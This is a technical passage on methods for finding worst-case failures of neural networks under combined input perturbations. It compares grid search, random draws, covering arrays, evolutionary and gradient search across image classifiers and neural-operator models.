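A failure can lie between grid points, so a tester should check whether a finer grid changes the result. Yang and colleagues used five values for each direction of shift and 31 for rotation, or 775 combinations per image. They retested some of their models with ten values for each direction of shift and 75 for rotation, or 7,500 combinations. Grid accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and by about 1.3 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version. They considered these reductions minor and kept the coarser grid.

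The coarse grid seems reasonable for comparing models, since the finer grid left the ranking of the three training methods unchanged on all three datasets. It is less reliable for measuring accuracy itself. In the largest drop, accuracy fell from 68.1% with the coarse grid to 65.7% with the finer one, so the coarse grid missed about one in 14 of the misclassified images found with the finer grid. All the models in this check had trained on the worst of ten random transformations, so the results may not apply to networks trained in other ways.

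The comparison also has a small flaw. Ten evenly spaced values from −3 to 3 skip zero, so the finer grid does not contain the coarser one, and an image could fail on the coarse grid and pass on the fine one. A tester can avoid this by adding a level halfway between each pair of adjacent levels. Five values become nine and 31 become 61, which gives 4,941 combinations. Because the new grid keeps every old point, accuracy can only fall or stay the same. The tester can repeat the step until accuracy stops falling, but ruling out failures between the points would still require a bound on how fast the margin changes.

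### Drawing combinations at random

Worst-of-k replaces the grid with k random draws from the perturbation set and keeps the worst result for each input. If a share p of the set causes failure, the chance that at least one draw finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In the two-strength example from the first section, about 17% of the square fails, so ten random draws find a failure about 85% of the time. The formula doesn't depend on the number of factors, so random draws remain practical when a full grid has too many points to test. However, the failing fraction p often shrinks as factors are added. If a failure requires each of ten changes to be in the upper half of its range, p is about 0.1%.

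The method does badly when failures are rare. If only 0.18% of the square in the example fails, ten draws find the failure less than 2% of the time, and a tester needs about 1,700 draws for a 95% chance of finding it. The nine-point grid finds it immediately because one of its points is (1, 1). Ten passes don't prove much either, because even if 26% of the set caused failures, ten draws would all pass about 5% of the time.

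When the draws come from a finite list, the tester can avoid repeats. Wan and Wang give the chance of finding at least one of h failures among n combinations in B runs as 1 − C(n − h, B)/C(n, B), where C(n, B) is the number of ways to choose B items from n. For three runs on the nine-point grid with its three failing points, the chance is 76%, compared with 70% if repeats are allowed.

Random draws are especially useful in training, where a full grid at every step would take too long. Yang and colleagues drew k transformations for each image at each step and trained on the worst one. For one of their methods, raising k from 1 to 10 increased grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.4% to 77.3%. Raising it to 20 added only 0.2 points and took about three times as long.

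### Corner tests and covering arrays

A corner test runs only the combinations in which every factor is at its greatest strength. For the two-strength example, that is a single run, and it finds the worst margin of −2.4. A factor that can change in two directions has two extremes, so a rotation and two shifts have eight corners, and ten such factors have 1,024. A corner test is likely to find the worst case if a stronger change is always more harmful. However, it misses failures that occur only at intermediate strengths. For two of Wan and Wang's models, 11–14% of the questions that passed every corner failed at some milder combination.

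A pairwise covering array, which includes milder levels, is a list of tests in which every pair of levels from any two factors occurs together at least once. According to *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010), a guide to testing conventional software from NIST, the US standards institute, the number of tests is proportional to v^t log n for n factors with v levels each, where t is the number of factors in each group to be covered. With t = 3, thirteen tests cover every three-way combination of levels for ten on–off settings, compared with 1,024 tests for the full grid. The reduction is greater for large systems. For 20 factors with five levels each, as few as 45 tests can cover every pair of levels, according to *Combinatorial Testing*, while the full grid needs about 95 trillion.

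The argument for covering arrays is that failures in conventional programs usually depend on only a few inputs. In a NASA application that NIST describes, 67% of failures required only one particular input value, 93% required at most two, and 98% required at most three. A faulty branch in a program typically runs whenever its two or three conditions hold, whatever the other inputs are. In a network, many small changes can together reduce the margin, so whether a pair of changes causes a failure may depend on the strengths of all the others.

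Two arrays can both cover every pair of levels and still find different failures. Suppose blur, rotation and noise can each be off or at full strength. One array covers every pair with four tests: no change, blur with rotation, blur with noise, and rotation with noise. It misses any failure that needs all three changes. Another array of four tests, with all three changes together and then each one alone, also covers every pair and does find that failure. Wan and Wang tried 64 equally valid arrays on one model, and the share of failing questions found ranged from 41% to 61%.

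How the tester defines the factors also affects the guarantee. Wan and Wang have 20 altered versions of each image and 20 of each question. If the tester treats these as two factors, covering every pair takes all 400 combinations. If the kind and strength of each change are separate factors, making four in total, 25 tests cover every pair. But then each kind of image change is tested with each kind of wording change only once, at one of 16 possible combinations of strengths.

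Researchers have applied these arrays to driving systems. *Evaluation of T Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2021) uses combinations of basic image transformations to test networks that predict a car's steering angle. A NIST page on autonomous systems quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, in which tests covering every group of three settings found all the listed types of fault. Search-based and random testing did not find them all in every experiment.

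The pass rate on a covering array is not an estimate of the accuracy users will experience, because the array gives rare and common combinations similar weight. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) draws a stronger conclusion from a small object detection experiment, that such tests will never reproduce the developer's own quality figures.

### Letting earlier results choose the next test

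Adaptive search uses the results so far to decide what to run next. In Bayesian optimisation, the tester fits a statistical model to the margins already measured. The model gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untested combination, and the tester next runs one whose margin could plausibly be very low. This works best with a few factors and a smooth response. The model can't predict a steep drop in the margin that no run has come near, so in the two-strength example only the uncertainty might lead the search to the failing corner.

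Evolutionary search keeps a population of combinations, recombines and mutates them, and retains the best. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) score each combination on how much it reduces accuracy and how closely the altered inputs still resemble the originals. They look for the best trade-offs, the combinations that no other combination beats on one goal without doing worse on the other. To find the true set, they first ran all 1,296 combinations of four changes at six levels each. The set had between 12 and 30 members, depending on the task and the measure of resemblance.

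The savings were modest, as TestNav had to run between 36% and 89% of the grid to find the whole set, though at best it did so 2.15 times sooner than its competitors. On a measure of how early the trade-offs are found, it came first in only three of eight settings, behind simpler greedy or single-score evolutionary searches in the other five. Arif and colleagues had also tuned TestNav on the same benchmarks. A tester who wants one severe failure instead of the whole set should need fewer runs, but TestNav scores each combination by average accuracy over the test inputs, so the worst condition it finds may not be the worst for a particular input.

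An older approach guides the search with a proxy for failure rather than failure itself. *DeepTest* (2017), which tests networks for self-driving cars, uses a greedy search to combine image transformations that raise neuron coverage, the extent to which the tests activate the network's units. Arif and colleagues ran searches on their image benchmark with various coverage measures as the only goal. Using one measure of resemblance, the best coverage measure found 90% of the trade-offs and the worst found about half, while TestNav found 99%.

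### Predicting the combinations that nobody runs

TestifAI, the framework in the *TESTIFAI* paper, uses test results for small combinations of changes to predict the results for larger ones. Each test applies one combination of strengths to the whole test set and measures the share of inputs that the model still gets right. Three changes with six levels each, including zero, give 216 tests: one with no change, 15 with one change active, 75 with two and 125 with all three. (If the order of the changes matters, there are 916.) TestifAI runs the 91 tests with at most two active changes and predicts the results of the other 125.

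The simplest prediction assumes that the changes act independently. If accuracy is 0.9 under one change, 0.8 under another and 0.7 under a third, the prediction for all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. To test the assumption, Arif and colleagues compare the products for pairs with the measured results. They add up

(r̂ − r)² / (r(1 − r)/N)

over the pairs, where r is the predicted accuracy, r̂ the measured accuracy and N the number of inputs. If the changes are independent, this sum approximately follows a chi-square distribution, so an unusually large value is evidence against independence. Suppose the prediction for one pair is 0.72 and the measurement is 0.70. With 1,000 inputs this pair adds about 2 to the sum, which is unremarkable, but with 10,000 it adds about 20, which is strong evidence of dependence. With enough inputs, a tester can reject independence over a gap too small to matter.

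The product rule has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that the model gets nearly everything right on unaltered inputs. An object detector with 82% accuracy would still score 82% under two harmless changes together, but the rule predicts 67%. Dividing every score by the accuracy on unaltered inputs first would fix this. Second, three changes can interact even if every pair of them is independent, although Arif and colleagues suggest that they probably don't. The failure that requires blur, rotation and noise together is an example.

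When the changes are not independent, TestifAI uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees. Each training example consists of the strengths of the changes in one test and whether the network classified one altered input correctly. The forest is trained only on tests with at most two changes active. Its predictions are averages of accuracies in that data, so they can't fall below the lowest accuracy there. If three changes together reduce accuracy below that minimum, the forest will overestimate it.

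Arif and colleagues compared the predictions with complete runs on five tasks: handwritten digits, small photographs, driving scenes, traffic signs and pairs of questions that may mean the same thing. They report an error below 7% for average accuracy over groups of tests. However, the group where all three strengths are at level 3 or higher contains only predicted tests, and its largest error was 10.9 percentage points. More than 90% of the errors on individual tests were within 10 percentage points, but that count includes the 91 tests used for training, so up to about 17% of the new predictions could have larger errors. They also chose the forest's settings by checking against real three-change results, which a user trying to avoid those runs would not have.

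Skipping 125 of the 216 tests saves 58% of the model runs. TestifAI saves more by feeding inputs through in batches of 100 and stopping a test when recent batches give very similar results. On four of the five tasks, this raised the saving to between 62% and 83%, in line with the 60–80% that Arif and colleagues claim overall. They also found that tests with one or two active changes were better training data than the same number of tests chosen at random. With four changes, this approach runs 171 of the 1,296 tests. They acknowledge that TestifAI may misjudge models with effects that appear only when three or more changes combine, and suggest running some of the larger combinations if a tester suspects such effects.

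TestifAI is most useful for finding conditions in which a model does badly on average. It does not predict the worst case for each input, because its training data don't include which input produced which result. Even perfect predictions for all 216 tests would not determine grid accuracy, which could be anywhere from zero to 99% if the model scored 99% on every test. A tester who keeps the individual results can at least find each input's worst result over the 91 tests that did run.

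### Using sensitivity to choose the factors

Removing one factor from a six-level grid divides the number of runs by six. It is tempting, then, to rank the factors by local sensitivity and keep only the highest. The danger is in discarding a factor that matters only in combination. Suppose the margin depends on the strengths of blur, a, and noise, c:

m = 1 − 0.1a − 2ac

On the unchanged image, the derivative with respect to c is zero. Noise alone at full strength also leaves the margin at 1, so a one-at-a-time test also makes noise look harmless. A tester who leaves out noise will find a worst margin of 0.9, but with both changes at full strength the margin is −1.1. NIST gives a similar example from ordinary software, in which faulty code runs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. Varying the volume while the pressure stays at 50 will never trigger the fault.

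The Morris method and total Sobol indices are safer for ranking factors because they also reflect interactions. For ten factors, the tester could run all 45 pairs at full strength, which takes far less work than the full grid. That would reveal the effect of noise here, but not an effect that appears only when three factors change together.

Another precaution is to assign random values to low-ranked factors left out of the grid, instead of fixing them at zero. In the example, full blur with a random amount of noise would expose the failure about 55% of the time.

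### Does the altered input still have the same answer?

In grid testing, the tester normally reuses the original input's correct answer for every altered version. This avoids working out a new answer for each combination of changes, but the reused answer is only right if the combined changes preserve it. Checking each change separately isn't enough, because blur and noise might each leave a digit readable but together make it illegible.

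Whether a change is acceptable also depends on the question. *VLTest* (2026) tests for failures caused by changing an image and its text together. In one case, the image change shifts the shading of some donuts and the text change rewords a question about their colour. The model answers "brown" to the original and to each change alone, but "yellow" to both together. The shading would not matter if the question were how many donuts there are, but for a question about colour, a person has to look at the altered picture before calling the answer wrong. Wan and Wang note that VLTest does check whether the answer is preserved. Its checks on the joint input rejected 19.7% of candidate joint failures, and checks on the matching control inputs rejected another 2.8%.

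Automatic similarity scores can filter out the worst inputs. TestifAI uses KID, which measures how far a set of altered images is from the originals. Arif and colleagues judged by eye that KID values up to about 0.06 were generally acceptable on one task, but they also show altered images with equal scores, some recognisable and some not. The choice of score also affects the search results. When the TestNav image experiments used KID instead of SSIM, which compares each altered image with its original, the number of three-change combinations among the 27 best trade-offs rose from 4 to 14.

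Human checks are more convincing, and a tester can keep their number manageable. Only failures need checking, because an unreadable input can create a false failure, but a pass on one does not affect the worst-case result. One valid failure per original input is enough, so the tester can show the failing combinations, starting with the mildest, to someone who has not seen the original and stop as soon as that person gives the correct answer.

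Wan and Wang had two people judge 300 of their edited questions, and all of them kept their meaning. This puts the true rate of preserved meaning at 98.7% or higher with 95% confidence. The check covered only the wording, so it would miss cases where the blurred photograph no longer shows the detail the question asks about.

Grading mistakes affect a worst-case score much more than an average. If a grader wrongly rejects one correct answer in 1,000, independently each time, average accuracy hardly changes. But a model that answers a question correctly under all 400 combinations will still appear to fail at least once about 33% of the time. Wan and Wang used another language model to grade answers that did not exactly match a reference. When they re-examined a targeted set of 71 recorded failures themselves, they upheld 57 (80%) after settling disputes about synonyms, reference answers and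 format.

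## Does worst-case search find failures that gradients miss?

Worst-case search finds failures that gradients miss when a test varies only a few numbers, such as a rotation angle and two shifts. On several image classifiers, a grid and even ten random draws exposed many failures that gradient search had missed. Gradient search works better when a test can change thousands of pixel values separately, because a grid would then have too many combinations to check and random draws almost never find a harmful one.

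Most studies of this question compare worst-case search with first-order search rather than with the first-order estimate. This comparison favors gradients, because first-order search also runs the network at each new point.

### Rotations and shifts

Later work builds on a comparison that Engstrom and colleagues published in 2017 and revised in 2019. They searched rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image size using worst-of-10, a gradient search, and the 775-point grid that Yang and colleagues later reused. The gradient search started from a random rotation and shift and took 200 steps, each 1% of the allowed range.

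The experiments used three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The table gives the percentage of images each network still classified correctly.

| Network | Unmodified | One random change | Gradient search | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31 | 94.23 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, trained against small pixel changes | 98.65 | 88.02 | 81.23 | 51.18 | 1.20 |
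| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on random rotations and shifts | 90.02 | 90.92 | 85.92 | 79.92 | 58.92 |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |
| ImageNet, trained on random rotations and shifts | 65.96 | 68.60 | 66.05 | 50.62 | 32.90 |

On the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random change, so the steps added almost nothing to the random starting point. They also took about 400 passes through the network (one forward and one backward per step), while worst-of-10 took ten.

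Ten random draws did so well because failures were common. One random change caused an error on 39% of CIFAR-10 images. If each image had failed on 39% of combinations, ten draws would have left less than 1% of images correct. They actually left 20% correct, so some images must have had far fewer harmful combinations than others, and the grid found errors on most of those images too.

Gradient search can also rank networks wrongly. When it chooses the rotations and shifts, the MNIST network trained against small pixel changes looks slightly more robust than the standard one (81% vs. 80% accuracy), but grid search shows that it is much less robust (1% vs. 26%).

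Rotating and shifting images causes many errors even when no content leaves the frame. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole image in view and trained new networks on the bordered images. Grid accuracy for the standard networks was only 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

A fairer objection is that their gradient search, as they describe it, started from only one point. If a tester ran it from ten random starts and kept the worst point visited, the result would be at least as bad for the network as worst-of-10 with the same draws, because the search would visit those ten points too. The experiment shows that gradient steps contributed little on these surfaces, which have many shallow dips and flat stretches, but it doesn't show that a gradient search with hundreds of restarts would fail.

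### Later tests on vision networks

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on networks that had trained against a gradient search over rotations and shifts. These are their CIFAR-10 results, again as percentages of images classified correctly:

| Images used in training | Unmodified | Gradient search | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and worst versions | 92.19 | 88.84 | 64.26 |
| Worst versions only | 91.83 | 89.87 | 69.74 |
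| Original and worst versions, with a penalty for differing scores | 89.70 | 88.15 | 77.72 |

The gradient search lowered accuracy by only 2 or 3 points, and it ranked the most robust of the three networks last, though both tests gave the same ranking on SVHN and CIFAR-100. The three networks may have learned to resist the gradient search specifically, which is a form of gradient masking. Such learned resistance can't explain the results of Engstrom and colleagues, because their networks had never trained against the gradient search.

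The same weak search still worked well for training. When Yang and colleagues used five gradient steps to choose training images and added the penalty, grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 77.8%, compared with 75.9% when they chose the worst of ten random versions with the same penalty. Without the penalty, the gradient search did not have this advantage. Success in training is no evidence that a search is strong enough for testing, because a test needs the worst example and training only needs harder-than-average ones.

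Larger networks also fail under combinations of simple changes. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) tested 18 ImageNet classifiers with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scale changes of up to 10%. Its search program, GeoRobust, reduced the accuracy of a large vision transformer from 83.4% to 49.2%. The most robust network, a large BEiT transformer, fell from 85.6% to 65.6%.

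GeoRobust uses no gradients. It builds on the DIRECT algorithm (short for "dividing rectangles"), which splits the range of strengths into rectangles and runs the model at the centre of each. A Lipschitz constant L would put a lower bound on the margin in each rectangle, but the tester doesn't know L. In each round, DIRECT therefore subdivides every rectangle that would have the lowest bound for at least one value of L. Small values of L favour rectangles with a low margin at the centre, and large values favour big rectangles that are mostly unexplored.

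In the version of the first section's two-strength example where blur lowers the margin slightly and rotation raises it slightly, a gradient search from the origin stops at (1, 0) and misses the failing corner. DIRECT finds a failure in seven runs. It starts at (0.5, 0.5) and then tries four points a third of the range away. The lowest margin among them is 0.43, at (0.83, 0.5), so DIRECT splits the rectangle around that point, tries (0.83, 0.83) and finds a margin of −0.87.

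*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) compared GeoRobust with gradient search on a system for landing aircraft by camera. The neural network YOLOv8-Pose finds the four corners of the runway in an image, and a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. The system fails if the position is wrong by more than 1,000 metres. The tests varied the camera's roll angle by up to 30 degrees, and some also varied the image contrast.

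Theau and Ducoffe report that gradient search often did worse than random sampling. GeoRobust found position errors above the limit, and within ten rounds it had narrowed the search to less than 20% of the original range. That narrowing is only trustworthy if the slope of the position error is bounded. The error can jump when the network switches from one candidate runway to another, so Theau and Ducoffe left out shifts.

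The researchers attribute the poor performance of gradient search to the shape of the surface, but their evidence doesn't rule out inaccurate gradients as a cause. The usual solver has no usable derivatives, so they replaced it with a differentiable one during the gradient search. On 1,000 images the two solvers had similar median errors, about 201 and 238 metres. However, the replacement was unstable on bad corner predictions, which are what a worst-case search looks for: its mean relative error was 58.6%, against a median of 6.8%. Close agreement on typical positions also doesn't prove that the replacement's gradients are accurate.

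### Sensor readings in a heat exchanger

In a test of image rotation, the tester already knows which few numbers to vary. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, studied a problem where the search also had to choose which inputs to change. They tested neural operators, networks that predict a whole physical field from a system's operating conditions. Their networks predict the pressure and flow at 3,977 points in a heat exchanger from 102 inputs, which are the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat entering through the wall at 100 positions.

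The tests allowed changes to one, three, five or ten of these inputs. Each new value had to lie within one standard deviation of the average in the training data. A model failed on a sample if its prediction changed by more than 30%, measured by Euclidean distance.

There are 171,700 ways to choose three inputs, so a full grid with ten levels for each input would need about 172 million runs per sample. Roy and colleagues instead used differential evolution, an evolutionary search. Each candidate lists the inputs to change and their new values. The program makes new candidates by adding the scaled difference between two existing ones to the best so far, and keeps those that change the prediction more. For three inputs, this takes at most about 18,000 runs.

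They also computed each model's Jacobian and the norm s_i of its column for each input i. To measure how evenly the sensitivity is spread, they calculated

d = (Σ s_i)² / Σ s_i²

which is 1 if only one input matters and 102 if all matter equally.

| Model | Mean column norm | d | Failures, one input changed | Three inputs | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 0.0023 | 31.9 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |
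| NOMAD | 0.0022 | 31.3 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |
| S-DeepONet | 0.0008 | 4.4 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| POD-DeepONet | 0.0003 | 1.0 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |

When the search changed one input, it ranked the models' fragility in nearly the opposite order to their mean column norms. MIMONet had the largest mean norm, which suggests the most fragility, and POD-DeepONet had the smallest. When the search changed three inputs, S-DeepONet failed about seven times as often as MIMONet, although its mean norm was only a third as large.

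Much of this error comes from using the mean, not from the derivatives themselves. The mean covers all 102 inputs, but the search changes only the few that matter most. POD-DeepONet is barely sensitive to the 100 heat values, which lowers its mean. A better measure of total sensitivity is the Euclidean length of the list of norms, which is roughly the mean times 102 divided by √d. This is about 0.030 for POD-DeepONet, 0.039 for S-DeepONet, 0.040 for NOMAD and 0.042 for MIMONet. MIMONet's value is 1.4 times POD-DeepONet's, whereas its mean is almost eight times as large. Nearly all of POD-DeepONet's sensitivity is in one input, while MIMONet's is spread over about 32, so it makes sense that changing a single input does more harm to POD-DeepONet.

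The Jacobian was best at identifying which inputs matter. For S-DeepONet, its column norms had a correlation of 0.99 with how often the search chose each input. Both were highest for the last few heat values. S-DeepONet processes the heat values in sequence, so the last ones have the most direct effect on its final internal state. The correlation was weaker for NOMAD (0.57) and MIMONet (0.50). For POD-DeepONet, allowing ten changes instead of one hardly raised the failure rate because, as the Jacobian shows, the other inputs had almost no effect.

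The Jacobian did not show the point at which a model fails. The failure rate depends heavily on how large a change in the prediction counts as failure. At a 10% threshold, altering one input is enough to make three of the models fail on every sample and NOMAD fail on 87% of samples. At a 40% threshold, with three inputs altered, S-DeepONet fails on 77.7% of samples and the other models fail on none.

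Roy and colleagues report that the linear approximation was accurate to within 8% for changes of one standard deviation, but the search could make larger changes. In their formula, the heat falls to zero at the ends of the wall, which is about two standard deviations below the average. The search replaces a value there with one that is within one standard deviation of the average, a change of about one to three standard deviations.

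Those changes also raise doubts about the perturbation set. Roy and colleagues describe their altered inputs as physically plausible because each value is within the normal range for the whole wall. However, if the 100 positions are evenly spaced, their formula never gives more than about 1,600 watts per square metre at the last three, and the search could insert only values from 6,285 to 18,891 there. The search may therefore have found S-DeepONet's response to heat profiles that the real wall would never produce.

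Another problem is that the study measured failure by comparing each new prediction with the model's own earlier prediction, not with a new simulation. In every successful one-input attack on MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet, the altered input was the speed or temperature of the incoming fluid. If the fluid really sped up, the pressure and flow should change, so part of a 30% change in the prediction could be correct. The test makes more sense for false sensor readings, where the heat exchanger stays the same and any change in the prediction is an error.

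### Gradient search against evolutionary search

Roy and colleagues also attacked the same models with projected gradient descent, using 100 steps and random restarts. Each cell gives the failure rate that gradient search found, followed by the rate for differential evolution. (The second figures differ somewhat from those above.)

| Model | One input | Three inputs | Five inputs | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
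| MIMONet | 0% / 12% | 10% / 16% | 10% / 30% | 36% / 36% |
| NOMAD | 16% / 12% | 30% / 22% | 44% / 50% | 82% / 66% |
| S-DeepONet | 8% / 26% | 6% / 94% | 22% / 100% | 44% / 100% |
| POD-DeepONet | 6% / 34% | 0% / 34% | 6% / 34% | 6% / 34% |

NOMAD is an important exception, where gradient search found more failures than differential evolution with one, three and ten inputs. Gradient search took about 5 seconds per sample, while differential evolution took between 30 seconds and 5 minutes, depending on the number of inputs. Roy and colleagues attribute this to NOMAD's smoother surface.

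They attribute the poor results for POD-DeepONet to nearly flat gradients. But POD-DeepONet depends on essentially one input, so a tester could find most of its one-input failures by moving that input to each end of its range. A gradient search that misses them may be poorly set up. The search used a step size of 0.01. If that means 0.01 standard deviations per step, 100 steps cover at most half of the allowed range. Engstrom and colleagues gave their search enough steps to cross the range twice.

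A test that allows changes to three inputs also allows every one-input change, so the true failure rate can't fall when the limit rises from one to three. In the table, the rate from gradient search fell on both S-DeepONet and POD-DeepONet, so the search missed failures it could have found with fewer changes. Differential evolution had a smaller drop on POD-DeepONet, from 73.6% with three inputs to 71.9% with five, when failure was set at a 20% change. Testers can check any search for such drops without knowing the true worst case.

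### Models that pass one gradient step

The clearest case of a gradient test giving false reassurance comes from adversarial training. Training with many gradient steps is slow, so researchers tried the fast gradient sign method, which takes one. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, showed that this can work if the step starts from a random point. They also described what they called *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a network's accuracy against projected gradient descent suddenly falls to around zero while it keeps doing well against single-step attacks.

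An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the margin is 1 at the original image, falls to −0.5 halfway along the gradient step and rises back to 1 at the end. A single-step attack runs the network only at the end, so it misses the failure. A search with shorter steps, or a grid with a point halfway along, finds it. The first-order estimate would also predict a failure, because extending the initial slope of −3 to the end of the step gives a margin of −2. Single-step training can produce such a surface because it corrects the network only at the end of the step.

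Researchers soon found remedies. Wong, Rice and Kolter stopped training when accuracy against a short iterated attack began to collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that a random start does not reliably prevent the breakdown. They added a penalty that keeps gradients at nearby points aligned, so that one step remains a good guide to the rest of the perturbation set. Kim, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-Step Adversarial Training*, checked several points along each step and trained on the nearest one that caused an error. These points in effect form a small one-dimensional grid along the direction set by the gradient.

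Catastrophic overfitting is evidence against single-step tests but not against gradient search in general, because projected gradient descent, the attack that exposed it, also uses gradients.

### When thousands of values can change

Gradient search works best when a test lets every pixel change by a small amount. In earlier work on such tests, searches from different starting points reached similarly high losses, and the main evidence for this is the many restarts run by Mądry and colleagues. Engstrom and colleagues contrast this agreement with their own scattered results for rotations and shifts. Similar losses don't prove that the search found the worst case, since every restart could have missed the same rare failure.

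A grid can't compete here. Even with only two levels per value, a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3,072 combinations, a number with 925 digits.

Random draws fail because the effects of their individual changes mostly cancel. Take the image from the second section and suppose its margin is linear. A single gradient then gives the harmful direction for each of the 3,072 values, and moving them all in those directions lowers the margin by about 0.096. A random draw that moves each value fully up or down gets about half the directions wrong, so it typically changes the margin by only about 0.0017, which is smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. The chance that a draw lowers the margin by even a tenth as much as the best attack is roughly one in 65 million.

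With three values instead of 3,072, the same kind of random draw would pick the best combination one time in eight. This is why ten random draws can beat 200 gradient steps at finding harmful rotations and shifts but are almost useless for finding harmful pixel changes.

The heat exchanger lies between these extremes. On S-DeepONet with three inputs changed, random changes caused a failure on 1.0% of samples, while differential evolution did so on 94.5%. The gap is partly due to how few inputs matter. If a failure requires changing at least two of the four most sensitive inputs, only about one in 290 random choices of three inputs includes at least two of them, and the new values must also be harmful.

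However, Roy and colleagues tried only 50 random changes per sample, while differential evolution could use up to about 18,000 runs. If every sample had the same failure rate of about one in 5,000 random changes, 50 draws would find a failure on about 1.0% of samples, which matches their result, and 18,000 draws would find one on about 97%. The true rate surely varies between samples, so 18,000 random draws would probably find failures on fewer samples than that. Still, their result doesn't establish how much of the advantage comes from the evolutionary search and how much from the extra runs.

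### What decides which search works

The number of values that can change matters most because it determines whether a grid search is practical. With three or four, a grid can cover the whole range at a chosen spacing, and it can't get stuck in local optima as a gradient search can. Random sampling is a good first test for any number of values if failures are common, as they were for rotated photographs.

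With hundreds or thousands of values, the tester needs a guide to where the failures are. Gradients are the best guide if the surface is smooth enough that searches from different starting points reach similar results. If the changes involve discrete choices, or the tester can't obtain gradients, an evolutionary search is a reasonable alternative, although it takes many more runs. NOMAD and S-DeepONet had the same 102 inputs, but a different search worked better on each, so the number of inputs alone doesn't determine which search to use. It is safer to run both searches on a sample of cases and keep the worse result for each case.

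Some problems call for both methods. Engstrom and colleagues tested networks against rotations, shifts and small pixel changes at once. They used a grid for the angle and the two shifts, since gradient search had done badly on those three values. For the pixels they used projected gradient descent, because there were thousands of values, too many for a grid to cover.

For S-DeepONet, a tester could use the Jacobian to choose which inputs to change and a grid to choose their values. Testing four inputs at ten levels each takes 10,000 runs, fewer than the evolutionary search could use for three inputs. This approach would be riskier for MIMONet, where the Jacobian matched the search's choices much less closely and the sensitivity was spread over about 32 inputs.

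## Why are model responses not smooth, and how does that affect each test?

A network's margin can bend, flatten or jump as its input changes. Some of this roughness comes from the network's own units, and some from the steps around it, such as rounding pixel values or turning scores into a label. It affects gradient tests more than grid tests, but a grid can also miss a failure that lies between its points.

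Different kinds of roughness cause problems for different methods. In the table below, the margin depends on a single strength a, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Property | Example of a margin | What goes wrong | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not differentiable | 1 − 4 max(0, a − 0.5) | No single slope at the kink, and no limit on curvature | Lipschitz bounds |
| Highly curved | The same margin with the kink rounded off | The slope is out of date after a short step | Gradient search with short steps |
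| Several dips (non-convex) | 0.7 + 0.5 cos(4πa) − 0.4a | Gradient search can stop in a shallow dip | A grid, or many starting points |
| Discontinuous | 1 below a = 0.5, and −1 from there on | The slope is zero on both sides of the jump, and no Lipschitz constant exists | Running the model at chosen points |

The third margin is smooth but has more than one dip, so a gradient search from a = 0 stops near 0.25, where the margin is about 0.1, and never reaches the failure near 0.75. Papers that maximise a loss instead of minimising a margin call this property non-concavity. The function |a − 0.5| has a kink but only one dip, so a gradient search with shrinking steps finds its lowest point.

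### Kinks and linear regions

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar et al., 2014) defines a *linear region* as a largest possible connected set of inputs on which the network is linear. Moving an input into another region switches at least one ReLU on or off. Since each ReLU has two states, a network with N ReLUs can have at most 2^N regions.

With one hidden layer, the limit is much lower because each ReLU makes only one straight cut through the input space. Twenty ReLUs and two inputs give at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions, while 2^20 is over a million. Deeper networks can have more regions because a layer can fold its input. For example, two ReLUs can compute |x|, which sends x and −x to the same value, so any kink a later layer makes appears on both sides of zero. Repeated folding makes the maximum number of regions grow exponentially with depth, as in the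 tent-shaped function from the second section.

Ordinary networks fall far below this maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proved that in networks with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of ReLUs, N. It also showed that adding a little random noise to the weights of a specially built sawtooth network destroys most of the teeth. When Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on handwritten digits, the number of regions along a line stayed close to N, and the distance from an image to the nearest kink was between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N.

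For 192 ReLUs, that distance is 0.002 to 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 784 pixels of a digit by a single grey level moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.11, at least 14 times as far. A gradient is therefore exact only for changes too small to see, but it often remains useful for larger ones because a single kink may hardly change the slope.

Hanin and Rolnick suggest the distance to the nearest kink as a rough lower bound on the distance to a failure, since two inputs in the same linear region are unlikely to get different labels. The argument is weak because a linear function can still cross zero inside a region, which changes the label. A network with no ReLUs has only one region and can still fail after a tiny change to its input.

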